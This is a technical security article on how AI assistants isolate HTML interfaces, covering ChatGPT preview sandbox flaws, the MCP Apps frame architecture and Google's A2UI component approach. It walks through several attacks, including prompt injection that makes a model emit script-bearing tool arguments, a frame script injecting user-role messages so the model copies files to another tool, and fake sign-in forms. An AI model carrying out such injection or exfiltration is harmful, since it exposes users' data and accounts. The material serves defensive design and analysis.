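OpenAI presumably approved YouTube so that ChatGPT could show videos. It could have approved only the address of the script that the video player needs, which would have excluded the address that returned the researchers' code. That would be safer, although a redirect on any approved address could bypass this restriction, as it could for Bing.

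A stronger policy doesn't rely on hosts at all. The server puts a random value, called a nonce, into the policy and into each script element that it writes itself:

```text
script-src 'nonce-R4nd0mV4lu3' 'strict-dynamic';
object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none';
```

The browser then refuses script elements in the HTML that lack the value. The script element in the researchers' frame would have lacked it, so the browser would have blocked the script even though it came from YouTube. This depends on the keyword `'strict-dynamic'`, which makes the browser ignore the policy's list of hosts. Without the keyword, a script normally needs only a valid nonce or a listed host, so adding a nonce would not have helped while YouTube was still on the list. The keyword also lets approved scripts load further scripts, so a library that takes a script's address from a message could reopen the hole.

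The server has to send a new nonce with every page. ChatGPT's policy had a nonce in 2024, but Imperva found that it stayed the same with a different account and network address. The researcher copied it into a script element in the uploaded file, and the browser accepted the script.

### Pop-ups from the same preview

A month before Parameter's report, OpenAI fixed a different flaw in the HTML preview. The security company Check Point had found that pages in the preview could open windows outside the sandbox, even in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the features through which prompt injection could send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists live web access, images in answers, Agent Mode and file downloads among the features the mode restricts or turns off. Check Point published its findings on November 5, according to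 the Russian news report *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*.

ChatGPT had tried to block pop-ups by using JavaScript to intercept the preview's attempts to open a window. But TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that the sandbox permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them escape the sandbox. Check Point's page created another frame inside itself and opened a window from there. The browser gives each new frame its own copy of the function that opens windows, and ChatGPT had not modified that copy. Neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted the resulting window.

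An attacker could exploit this by getting someone to chat with a malicious custom GPT. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, the window could send the victim's messages to the attacker's server or imitate a ChatGPT update to trick the victim into installing malware. If the victim was signed out, it could also send the main window to a fake sign-in page.

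In a browser, the user had to open the preview. ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application, opened windows without a click, so the messages could be sent out without any sign on the screen.

Clubic reports that the attack leaked messages exchanged with the malicious GPT, which fits the mechanism better than TechRadar's headline about the victim's entire chat history. The sandbox still kept the preview from reading ChatGPT's cookies and storage, so the page could send out only what the model had written into it. Parameter's script ran in ChatGPT's own origin, so it could fetch other conversations by itself.

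OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions on September 18, and Check Point confirmed in a new test that the method no longer worked. This change could not have stopped Parameter's attack, which opened no windows. Removing the permissions was still a sounder repair than improving the interception script, because the browser applies a frame's sandbox restrictions to every frame nested inside it. A test of a preview should therefore try each forbidden action both from the preview itself and from a frame that the preview creates.

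## MCP Apps: rules for isolating HTML supplied to an AI assistant

The developers of Open WebUI and ChatGPT each made their own rules for isolating a preview. For HTML from another company, several assistants now follow the same published rules, called MCP Apps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside programs, called servers. A server offers tools, such as a room search, which the model can call through the application it runs in, called the host.

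MCP Apps is an official extension of MCP that lets a server also supply an HTML interface. If the hotel runs a server, a guest who asks Claude or ChatGPT for a room can get a table with filters and a booking button inside the conversation. Developers from OpenAI, Anthropic and an earlier project called MCP-UI designed the extension, and Model Context Protocol (2026) declared it ready for production on January 26, 2026. The first hosts were Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and a test version of Visual Studio Code. The Agentic AI Foundation also lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Postman as hosts.

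The current stable specification for MCP Apps, in *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), is dated 2026-01-26. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the latest version of MCP itself. Extensions have their own version numbers, so the July release did not replace the rules for interfaces.

### From declaration to display

When a host connects to the hotel's server, the server lists its tools. The entry for the room search names the page that should display its results:

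```json
{
  "name": "find_rooms",
  "_meta": { "ui": { "resourceUri": "ui://hotel/rooms" } }
}
```

An address beginning with `ui://` refers to an HTML page that the host requests from the server through MCP. The page is a template that contains a layout and scripts but no room data. The host can fetch it before anyone searches for a room, which saves time later and lets the host inspect it.

With the page, the server declares the domains that the page needs. There are separate lists for network requests, for resources such as scripts and images, for nested frames, and for the base address of relative links. The host must turn these lists into a Content Security Policy. If the server declares nothing, the host must use a strict default, which resembles the policy in Datasette Apps:

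| Type of content | Allowed by default |
|---|---|
| Scripts and styles | Written into the page itself (inline) or loaded from the frame's own origin |
| Images, audio and video | Embedded in the page as data or loaded from the frame's own origin |
| Network requests made by scripts | None |
| Other resources, such as fonts and nested frames | None |

Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* explains that an MCP App has no server of its own at the frame's origin. The page therefore has to get its data from the host. A host may make the content security policy stricter, but it must not allow a domain that the server didn't declare.

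The specification's sample code builds a slightly looser policy than this default. The policy allows network requests to the frame's own origin even when the server has declared nothing, so a developer who copies the code breaks a mandatory rule. The difference probably matters little if the frame's origin serves only a fixed page.

The resource list may be broader than a server needs, because it covers scripts, styles, images, fonts and media together. If the hotel's page needs one font from another company, the policy also lets it load scripts and images from there. Developers may also declare more domains than they need, because a missing one breaks the interface. Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Two Iframes*, reports seeing missing domains cause failures in production and rejections from ChatGPT's app store. For a time, ChatGPT's developer mode did not enforce the policy,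 so pages with missing domains worked until developers released them.

Once the frame has loaded, the page sends the host a greeting and the host replies with details such as the colour theme and language. After the page has confirmed that it is ready, the host sends it the arguments of the tool call and then the result. The two communicate through `postMessage` in JSON-RPC, a simple format in which each message names a method and its parameters. If the guest changes the search to two nights, the page can send this:

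```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "find_rooms", "arguments": { "nights": 2 } }
}
```

The host decides whether to pass the call on to the hotel's server. The page can also ask the host to open a link, add a message to the conversation, or give the model information for later turns. All of these requests go through the host in one format, so the host can log them.

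### Why the page sits in two frames

The simplest way to display the hotel's page would be to put its HTML into the `srcdoc` attribute of an ordinary frame. The frame would have the host's origin and policy, like the frame in the attack on ChatGPT. According to Barthelet, ChatGPT's policy requires a fresh nonce on every script. The hotel's scripts don't have one, so the browser would block them and the table would stay empty. If the host relaxed its policy, the scripts would run, but they could also read the host's local storage.

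Sandboxing the page with only `allow-scripts` would protect the host, but the page would lose storage and cookies because its opaque origin has none. Adding `allow-same-origin` would restore the host's origin, as it did in Open WebUI. The host could instead load the page from the hotel's own web address, but then the host's policy would have to list the domain of every company that ever publishes an app.

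Ruben Casas ran into this last problem while building an MCP-UI client at Postman, a company that makes tools for software developers. The solution, according to Casas, in *I Reverse Engineered ChatGPT Apps Iframe Sandbox*, was a frame inside another frame. Casas later found much the same arrangement in ChatGPT, and the specification now requires it for every host that is a web page:

1. The host loads a small fixed page into the outer frame, from a different origin. This is the only origin that the host's policy has to allow for frames.
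2. The fixed page tells the host that it is ready, and the host sends it the hotel's HTML and the declared domains.
3. The fixed page creates the inner frame, puts the HTML into it and applies the policy.
4. From then on, the fixed page passes messages between the hotel's page and the host.

The outer frame must have both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`, the pair that exposed session tokens in Open WebUI. But in MCP Apps the frame keeps the fixed page's origin, where the host stores nothing of value, so the hotel's page can use storage without being able to read the host's.

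Apps also need protection from each other. A host can serve the same fixed page from a different subdomain for each app, so the browser treats the apps as different origins. To form the subdomain, Claude hashes the server's address into a string of letters and digits and puts the first 32 characters in front of `claudemcpcontent.com`. The hotel's server therefore always gets the same origin, which is different from that of another company's server.

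Salomon and colleagues require only that the outer frame's origin differ from the host's. They let each host choose the origins of individual apps, and note that the default is typically one origin per conversation. If the hotel's page and a bank's page shared an origin, a script in one could read the other's storage, and possibly the other page's contents while both were open.

The inner frame can have the same origin as the outer one, which lets its scripts change the outer page, including the code that relays messages. So the host must check messages itself rather than rely on the outer page to filter them. The policy also has to cover the outer page, as it does in Barthelet's description. If it covered only the inner page, a script could send data to any server by adding an image to the outer page with the data in the image's address.

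### Required and optional protections

The specification distinguishes between what a host must, should and may do:

| Rule for the host | Status |
|---|---|
| Display every interface in a sandboxed frame | Required |
| On a web page, use an outer frame with a different origin | Required |
| Enforce a policy built from the declared domains, or the strict default | Required |
| Refuse calls from the page to tools that are closed to interfaces | Required |
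| Keep a log of the policies it applies | Recommended |
| Warn users when an interface needs outside domains | Recommended |
| Ask the user before passing on a tool call or message from the page | Optional |
| Keep its own list of allowed or blocked domains | Optional |

Salomon and colleagues also want hosts to check incoming messages, log the page's calls, look through templates for malicious code and warn users about suspicious ones. They list these as expected behaviour without marking them as required. Hosts that follow the specification can therefore differ a good deal in how much they inspect.

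### Fixed template, changing data

In MCP-UI, a server returned the interface as part of each tool result, so each call could return different HTML. MCP Apps separates the template from the data. A host can review the template once, store its hash, and detect if the server later sends a different template.

The data changes with every call. Some of it comes from the server, such as room names and guests' reviews. The arguments of the tool call also reach the page, and the model writes those. Suppose `find_rooms` takes an argument called `intro`, a sentence from the model to put above the table, and the template contains this:

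```js
app.ontoolinput = (input) => {
  intro.innerHTML = input.arguments.intro;
};
```

A hidden instruction in an email or web page could make the model include the failing image from the first section. The image's error handler would then run in the hotel's frame, because the default policy allows inline scripts. The template would still be the one the host reviewed, with the same hash.

A review for malicious code would probably pass this template, because the line is careless rather than malicious. A developer could find the line by searching for `innerHTML` and fix it by using `textContent` instead. A host could also require Trusted Types in its policy, which would make the line fail but would probably break many harmless interfaces too.

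Hosts may send the arguments in pieces while the model is still writing them. A template that displays these pieces must treat each one as text, or it repeats the mistake in Copilot's page.

The separation also depends on how a server's developers use it. A toolkit for the web framework Nuxt writes each call's data into the HTML so that the page can show it as soon as it opens. The page then differs from one call to the next, so a hash of the whole page is no use to the host. The server also has to escape the data correctly for where it appears in the HTML.

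MCP Appium, a server that AI assistants use to test mobile apps, had a tool that returned an HTML page listing the buttons and text fields of the app under test. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-58500 Detail* (2026), the server copied their labels into the HTML without escaping them. Anyone who controlled the tested app could put a script in a label, and the script ran when the tester's assistant displayed the page. The script could call the server's tools through `postMessage`, for example to take screenshots. GitLab's *GHSA-x975-rgx4-5fh4* (2026) rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and lists 1.85.10 as the first fixed version.

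The page used the older MCP-UI format, but the mandatory rules of MCP Apps would not have prevented the XSS. They would have limited the script to tools on the same server, so it could still have reached the screenshots.

### What a script in the frame can reach

According to *The New MCP Specification* by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, an attacker who exploits stored XSS in an MCP App could read whatever the panel displays, show deceptive content, ask for sensitive information and send the results to their own server. In the hotel example, the attacker could read the guest's name and booking.

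Sending the data out is harder than they suggest, because the default policy blocks requests to an attacker's server. The script needs some other way out:

- It can contact any domain that the server declared. This helps if the attacker can read what arrives there, for instance through an account with the same service.
- It can ask the host to open a link that contains the data. The host may refuse or ask the user first.
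- It can call a tool on the hotel's server that stores text where the attacker can see it, such as one that posts a review.

The last route depends on which tools the page may call. By default, both the model and the page can use every tool on the server. A developer can limit a tool to the model, and the host must then refuse calls to it from the page. The hotel should limit its tools for posting reviews and cancelling bookings this way, unless the page has buttons for those actions. The page can't call tools on other servers.

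Kale (2026) takes a more alarming view in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. Kale accepts that the sandbox limits a takeover, but points out that the host has access to source code, terminals, files and every other connected server. A script in the frame can reach these only by getting the model to use them.

A script in the page could use the page's messages to the conversation for prompt injection. The page can send text that appears in the conversation with the role of the user, and the specification recommends that the host keep that role. It can also add information to the model's context for the next turn, which the host may show to the user but doesn't have to. Through either route, the script could, for example, ask the model to read a file with another server's tool and pass the contents to the hotel server's tool. Kale doesn't describe a test of such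 an attack, and its success would depend on the model and the host's safeguards. A cautious host could mark text from an interface so that the model doesn't mistake it for the user's own request.

### What consent covers

In a post about the July release of MCP, Model Context Protocol (2026) stated that every action started by an interface goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. The specification doesn't guarantee this, because it lets each host decide whether to ask for the user's consent. Even if the path is the same, a host that lets the model search for rooms without asking will presumably let the page do so too.

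Asking the guest to approve every call is also impractical. An interface is meant to let the guest sort and filter without typing a new request, and a dialog after each click would make that too tedious. Hosts will probably ask only about calls that change something, such as making a booking. This protects the guest from bookings made without their knowledge, but a malicious script can display a false reason for the dialog just before it opens, and the guest may approve the call.

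No dialog appears when a script reads what is already in the frame or when a guest types into it. The frame can contain a form that asks for the password to the guest's Claude account, and neither the sandbox nor the policy can detect that the form is fraudulent. A malicious server doesn't need XSS for this, because it can put the form in its template and receive the password through an ordinary tool call. If the host logs such calls in full, the log will contain the password too.

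Salomon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise hosts to mark the boundaries of an interface clearly, but other parts of their specification make those boundaries harder to see. A host can pass its colours and fonts to the page so that the two match, and a server can request a frame without a border or ask to fill the whole screen. These options make legitimate interfaces more pleasant, but they also help a fake sign-in form look like the host's own. A host can ignore the request for a borderless frame and always show the server's name above the page, outside the frame, where the page can't cover it.

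The project advises users to vet servers thoroughly before connecting them. This helps against a dishonest company, but few users could detect XSS in an honest company's template.

### Flaws in hosts

Researchers seem to have published little about flaws in the frames that hosts build for MCP Apps. The attack on ChatGPT's HTML preview involved a different feature, but a host that displays MCP Apps also needs to check the sender in every message listener on its main page.

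A flaw in 5ire, another assistant that connects to MCP servers, didn't involve MCP Apps but shows the risk of displaying untrusted HTML without isolating or cleaning it. According to the security company PointGuard AI, event handlers in that HTML ran in 5ire's own window, where scripts could use program functions that a web page doesn't normally have, including one that added new MCP servers. A local MCP server is a program that the client starts, so an attacker could use this function to run commands on the user's computer. Version 0.15.3 fixed the flaw.

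A faulty frame is more dangerous in a desktop program like 5ire than in a website, because a script that escapes may reach the whole computer. But the specification requires the outer frame only for hosts that are web pages, and its diagram for desktop programs shows a single frame. Claude's desktop program uses two frames, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting MCP Apps*.

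## A2UI: interfaces built from approved components instead of HTML

MCP Apps lets a server write HTML and then isolates it. With Google's A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), the agent normally sends a description of what to show, such as a date field above a button, instead of HTML. The application then draws the interface with components that its developers chose. Google published the project in December 2025 and released version 1.0, the first stable version, on November 11, 2026. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) lists Atlassian, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it.

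Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant booking in which the user types a time, learns that it is taken, and has to ask for others. A form would be quicker, but the agent may run on another company's server, and the application shouldn't let that company edit its page. Google considered sandboxed HTML too heavy and too hard to match to the application's design, and wanted a format that was "safe like data, but expressive like code". For security, Google also wanted to avoid running code written by a model, so A2UI lets the agent request only components from a catalogue, a list approved by the application's developers.

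### A booking card as data

Suppose the hotel's assistant wants to offer a guest a card with a sentence, a date field and a button. In version 1.0 it could send this:

```json
{
  "version": "v1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "booking",
    "catalogId": "https://hotel.example/catalog",
    "components": [
      { "id": "root", "component": "Column",
        "children": ["intro", "date", "book"] },
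      { "id": "intro", "component": "Text",
        "text": "Choose your arrival date." },
      { "id": "date", "component": "DateTimeInput",
        "enableDate": true, "value": { "@path": "/arrival" } },
      { "id": "book", "component": "Button", "child": "label",
        "action": { "event": { "name": "book_room",
          "context": { "arrival": { "@path": "/arrival" } } } } },
      { "id": "label", "component": "Text", "text": "Book" }
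    ],
    "dataModel": { "arrival": "2026-12-18" }
  }
}
```

The components form a flat list and refer to each other by name. The column called `root` holds the sentence, the date field and the button. The `@path` entries connect the field and the button to the same stored value, so when the guest picks another date, the button sends the new one. The catalogue's identifier looks like a web address, but the application only compares it with the names of catalogues it already has, so an agent can't add components by linking to its own catalogue.

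The part of the application that draws the card is called the renderer. The project's specification, A2UI (2025), describes several checks:

1. The message must be of a known type, such as one that creates a card or updates its contents.
2. Each component must belong to a catalogue, either one that it names itself or the card's default. Otherwise the renderer reports an error and doesn't draw the component.
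3. The component's properties must fit its schema, a formal list of the properties it can have and the type of each. A number where the schema requires text fails the check, and so does an unlisted property such as `onclick`.
4. A catalogue can also restrict nesting, for instance by allowing menu items only inside a menu.

If the model adds a component called `RoomTour` that the hotel never registered, the check fails, and the renderer has no code to draw it either. The application can send back a `VALIDATION_FAILED` error with the position of the fault, and the model can try again. By contrast, a browser creates an element even for an HTML tag with an invented name, and event handlers on that element work.

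A2UI's software kits for agents can run such checks before sending anything, according to the project's *Roadmap*. This saves time, but the hotel's application still has to check every message itself, because another company's agent might skip the checks. A model that sometimes writes an invalid card makes the assistant less reliable, but retrying doesn't help an attacker get an unregistered component onto the page, because the checks are ordinary code.

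### What the button can trigger

A button can either send an event to the agent or call a function that the application's developers have registered, such as `openUrl`, which opens a web address. The button in the example sends an event containing the name `book_room`, the chosen date, the time and the identifiers of the card and the button. The agent's server then determines what happens next.

Each function has a rule about what may call it. The agent can't call `openUrl` directly, and the renderer must not run it unless the user has just clicked something. This keeps a card from opening windows as soon as it appears.

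The rules for unknown functions are looser than those for unknown components. If the renderer has no function with the requested name, it passes the call to the agent. A displayed value can depend on such a call, so a card might be able to send the agent what a guest has typed before the guest presses any button. The specification states that typing alone sends nothing, but doesn't explain how the two rules fit together. An application can avoid the problem by forwarding only calls to functions that its developers have approved.

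### The same card as HTML

The HTML version is much shorter:

```html
<p>Choose your arrival date.</p>
<form action="/book">
  <input type="date" name="arrival">
  <button>Book</button>
</form>
```

Any browser can display the HTML version without a catalogue or a renderer, but the model can add anything else that HTML allows. The table compares what happens if the hotel inserts this version through `innerHTML` with what happens in A2UI.

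| Change made by the model | HTML through `innerHTML` | A2UI |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the failing image from the first section to the sentence | Its error handler runs | The tag appears as text, if `Text` is written safely |
| Adds a click handler to the button | The handler runs on a click | The schema check fails |
| Adds a frame with a script in it | The script runs in the hotel's origin | The check fails, unless the catalogue has a component for frames |
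| Sends the form to another server | The browser sends the date there | The button's event has no field for a destination |

A sanitiser could remove the handlers and the frame from the HTML version. But DOMPurify allows forms by default, so the developer would also have to control where the form sends its data.

### A script in a valid message

In August 2026 Google disclosed an XSS flaw in A2UI's web library. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-10032 Detail* (2026), the `openUrl` function passed the agent's URL to the browser without checking its scheme. A malicious agent could give a button a `javascript:` URL, and the code would run in the application's origin when the user clicked. `openUrl` belongs to the Basic Catalog, A2UI's standard set of components and functions, which was on by default.

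This attack broke none of the rules described above. The button and the function were in the catalogue, the address was text, as the schema required, and the user had clicked. The function's own code should have checked the address and rejected anything other than an ordinary web address, but it did not.

Lutra Security's *Arbitrary JavaScript Execution via openUrl in @a2ui/web_core* (2026) lists versions 0.9.0 to 0.10.1 of the library as affected. The severity is critical according to the record's description, but its score is 6.1 out of 10, which is medium. The score is based partly on the fact that nobody had reported an exploit.

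A2UI is safer than HTML because its renderer supports only a short list of components and functions. A team can review all of them, whereas nobody can review everything a browser might do with HTML. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* goes too far in describing A2UI as "inherently secure" on the grounds that it transmits data instead of code. HTML is also only data until a browser parses it, and the address in the button was data until `openUrl` used it. Google's original announcement more cautiously describes the catalogue as a way to reduce the risk.

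### Checks that remain with the application

The `Text` component in the Basic Catalog supports simple Markdown, so some renderers will convert the model's text to HTML. A Markdown program with safe defaults can become unsafe if a developer changes its settings. OSV's *GHSA-fpw4-p57j-hqmq* describes this happening in Paperclip, an application that doesn't use A2UI. Its shared Markdown component replaced the built-in check of link addresses with a function that returned every address unchanged. Anyone in a company could then post a link that ran a script in a colleague's session. The hotel can make its `Text` component display only plain text, or use a Markdown program that blocks raw HTML and test it with a `javascript:` link.

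Every component or function that uses a web address needs to check it, because a schema that requires only text will accept any address. Links need the same scheme check as in Markdown, and images also need a short list of approved hosts because of attacks like SearchLeak. A2UI makes a variation of that attack possible because a component's properties can depend on what the user types. If an image's address includes the value of a text field, the browser may send out the new value each time it changes. A catalogue can avoid this if its image component accepts only the number of a photo in the hotel's own collection.

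When the server receives an action such as `book_room`, it must check that the signed-in guest is allowed to make the change. A correctly formatted message doesn't prove permission, because a guest can forge one with the browser's developer tools, or a prompt injection can make the agent put another guest's booking number into a button. Microsoft gives similar advice for AG-UI, a protocol that often carries A2UI messages, and treats everything from the user's side as untrusted.

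The application also has to check where a request comes from. The iPhone version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, accepted A2UI requests from ordinary pages on the local network as if they came from its own interface. OSV's *GHSA-4p4f-fc8q-84m3* (2026) reports that an attacker's page could start tasks in the user's session and use up the user's budget, but couldn't perform owner-only actions or run programs on the computer. Version 2026.4.2 restricted these requests to trusted pages.

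A schema can't check whether a card is misleading. A button labelled "Cancel" can send `book_room`, and a text field can ask for a password. The agent can also write the description of what the user did, such as "Submitted order #123", so a log should record the actual event and its values as well. A false card may be more convincing than a false page in a frame, because the application draws the card itself. The hotel's application should therefore show its own confirmation before it books a room, with the date and price from its own database. It should also label cards that come from another company's agent.

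Larger components reduce what the model can falsify. The hotel could register a `BookingCard` that accepts only a room number and fetches the description, photo and price itself. The model then couldn't invent a price, though it could still choose the wrong room.

### The limits of a catalogue

One objection to A2UI is that an agent can build only what the developers anticipated. The Basic Catalog has 18 components, including lists, tabs, sliders and a video player, but no map or chart. Angular Architects' *Custom Catalogs in A2UI* argues that this catalog "rarely suffices" for a specialised subject. For example, a boarding pass made of generic cards and lists looks arbitrary.

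Developers can write their own components, and most companies will have to. But each new component takes work on every platform the application supports and adds code that handles a model's output. A2UI's *Defining Your Own Catalog* advises developers to register only components they trust and to leave out those with dangerous abilities. A2UI's *Custom Component Catalogs* adds that they should always validate the properties an agent sends. A flexible component saves developers from writing many narrow ones, but it gives an attacker more ways to misuse it. For example, a component that passes any HTML it receives to `innerHTML` would bring back the risk of cross-site scripting, even if every message passed the schema check.

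A list of components can't express the logic that a game or a drag-and-drop task board needs, so A2UI also documents a way to place a complete MCP App inside a card. Google recommends this for complex parts of an interface that have to keep track of a lot of changing information. The application's developers add a component called `McpApp` to the catalogue. This component displays the HTML in two nested frames, much as MCP Apps does.

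A2UI's guide to this component forbids `allow-same-origin` on the inner frame, which leaves the page without storage. But the outer frame comes from the application's own origin, although MCP Apps requires a different one, so isolation depends only on the inner frame's permissions. If a developer adds `allow-same-origin` so that a game can save its score, the game's scripts can read the application's data, as scripts could in Open WebUI. The guide also lists `allow-popups` among the permissions but then recommends omitting it, which is safer.

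In the guide's sample code, the component has one property for the HTML and another for the tools the page may call. If the agent fills in both, a prompt injection could supply a malicious program and give it permission to use those tools. Instead, the application itself should set the list of permitted tools and load pages only from servers it has approved.

An embedded page can also affect what appears outside its frame. In one of A2UI's samples, dragging a task on an isolated board updates, without involving the agent, counters that the application draws beside the board. The board can't access the page's DOM, but its values reach an ordinary `Text` component. The application should limit which values the frame can change, and `Text` has to handle them like any other untrusted text.

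### Plain text, components or isolated HTML

| | Plain text | Approved components | Isolated HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can create | Sentences | Any arrangement of components that the developers have built | Almost any web page, including its scripts |
| What the application relies on to prevent XSS | One safe way of inserting text | The schema check and the code of every component and function | The browser, the frame's permissions and the main page's message listeners |
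| Ways to send data out | None, unless the user follows an address in the text | Links, images and actions that the components allow | Anything that the frame's policy and permissions leave open |
| Means of deception | False statements | False statements in the application's own design | A complete imitation of another page, inside the frame |
| Work for the developers | Almost none | New code for each kind of component | Building and testing the isolation once |

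In the same conversation, the hotel could answer a question about breakfast in plain text, take a booking with components, and show an interactive floor plan in an isolated frame. The application's code should decide when a frame is allowed. If the model decided, an instruction hidden in a guest's review could cause it to use a frame when plain text would have been enough.
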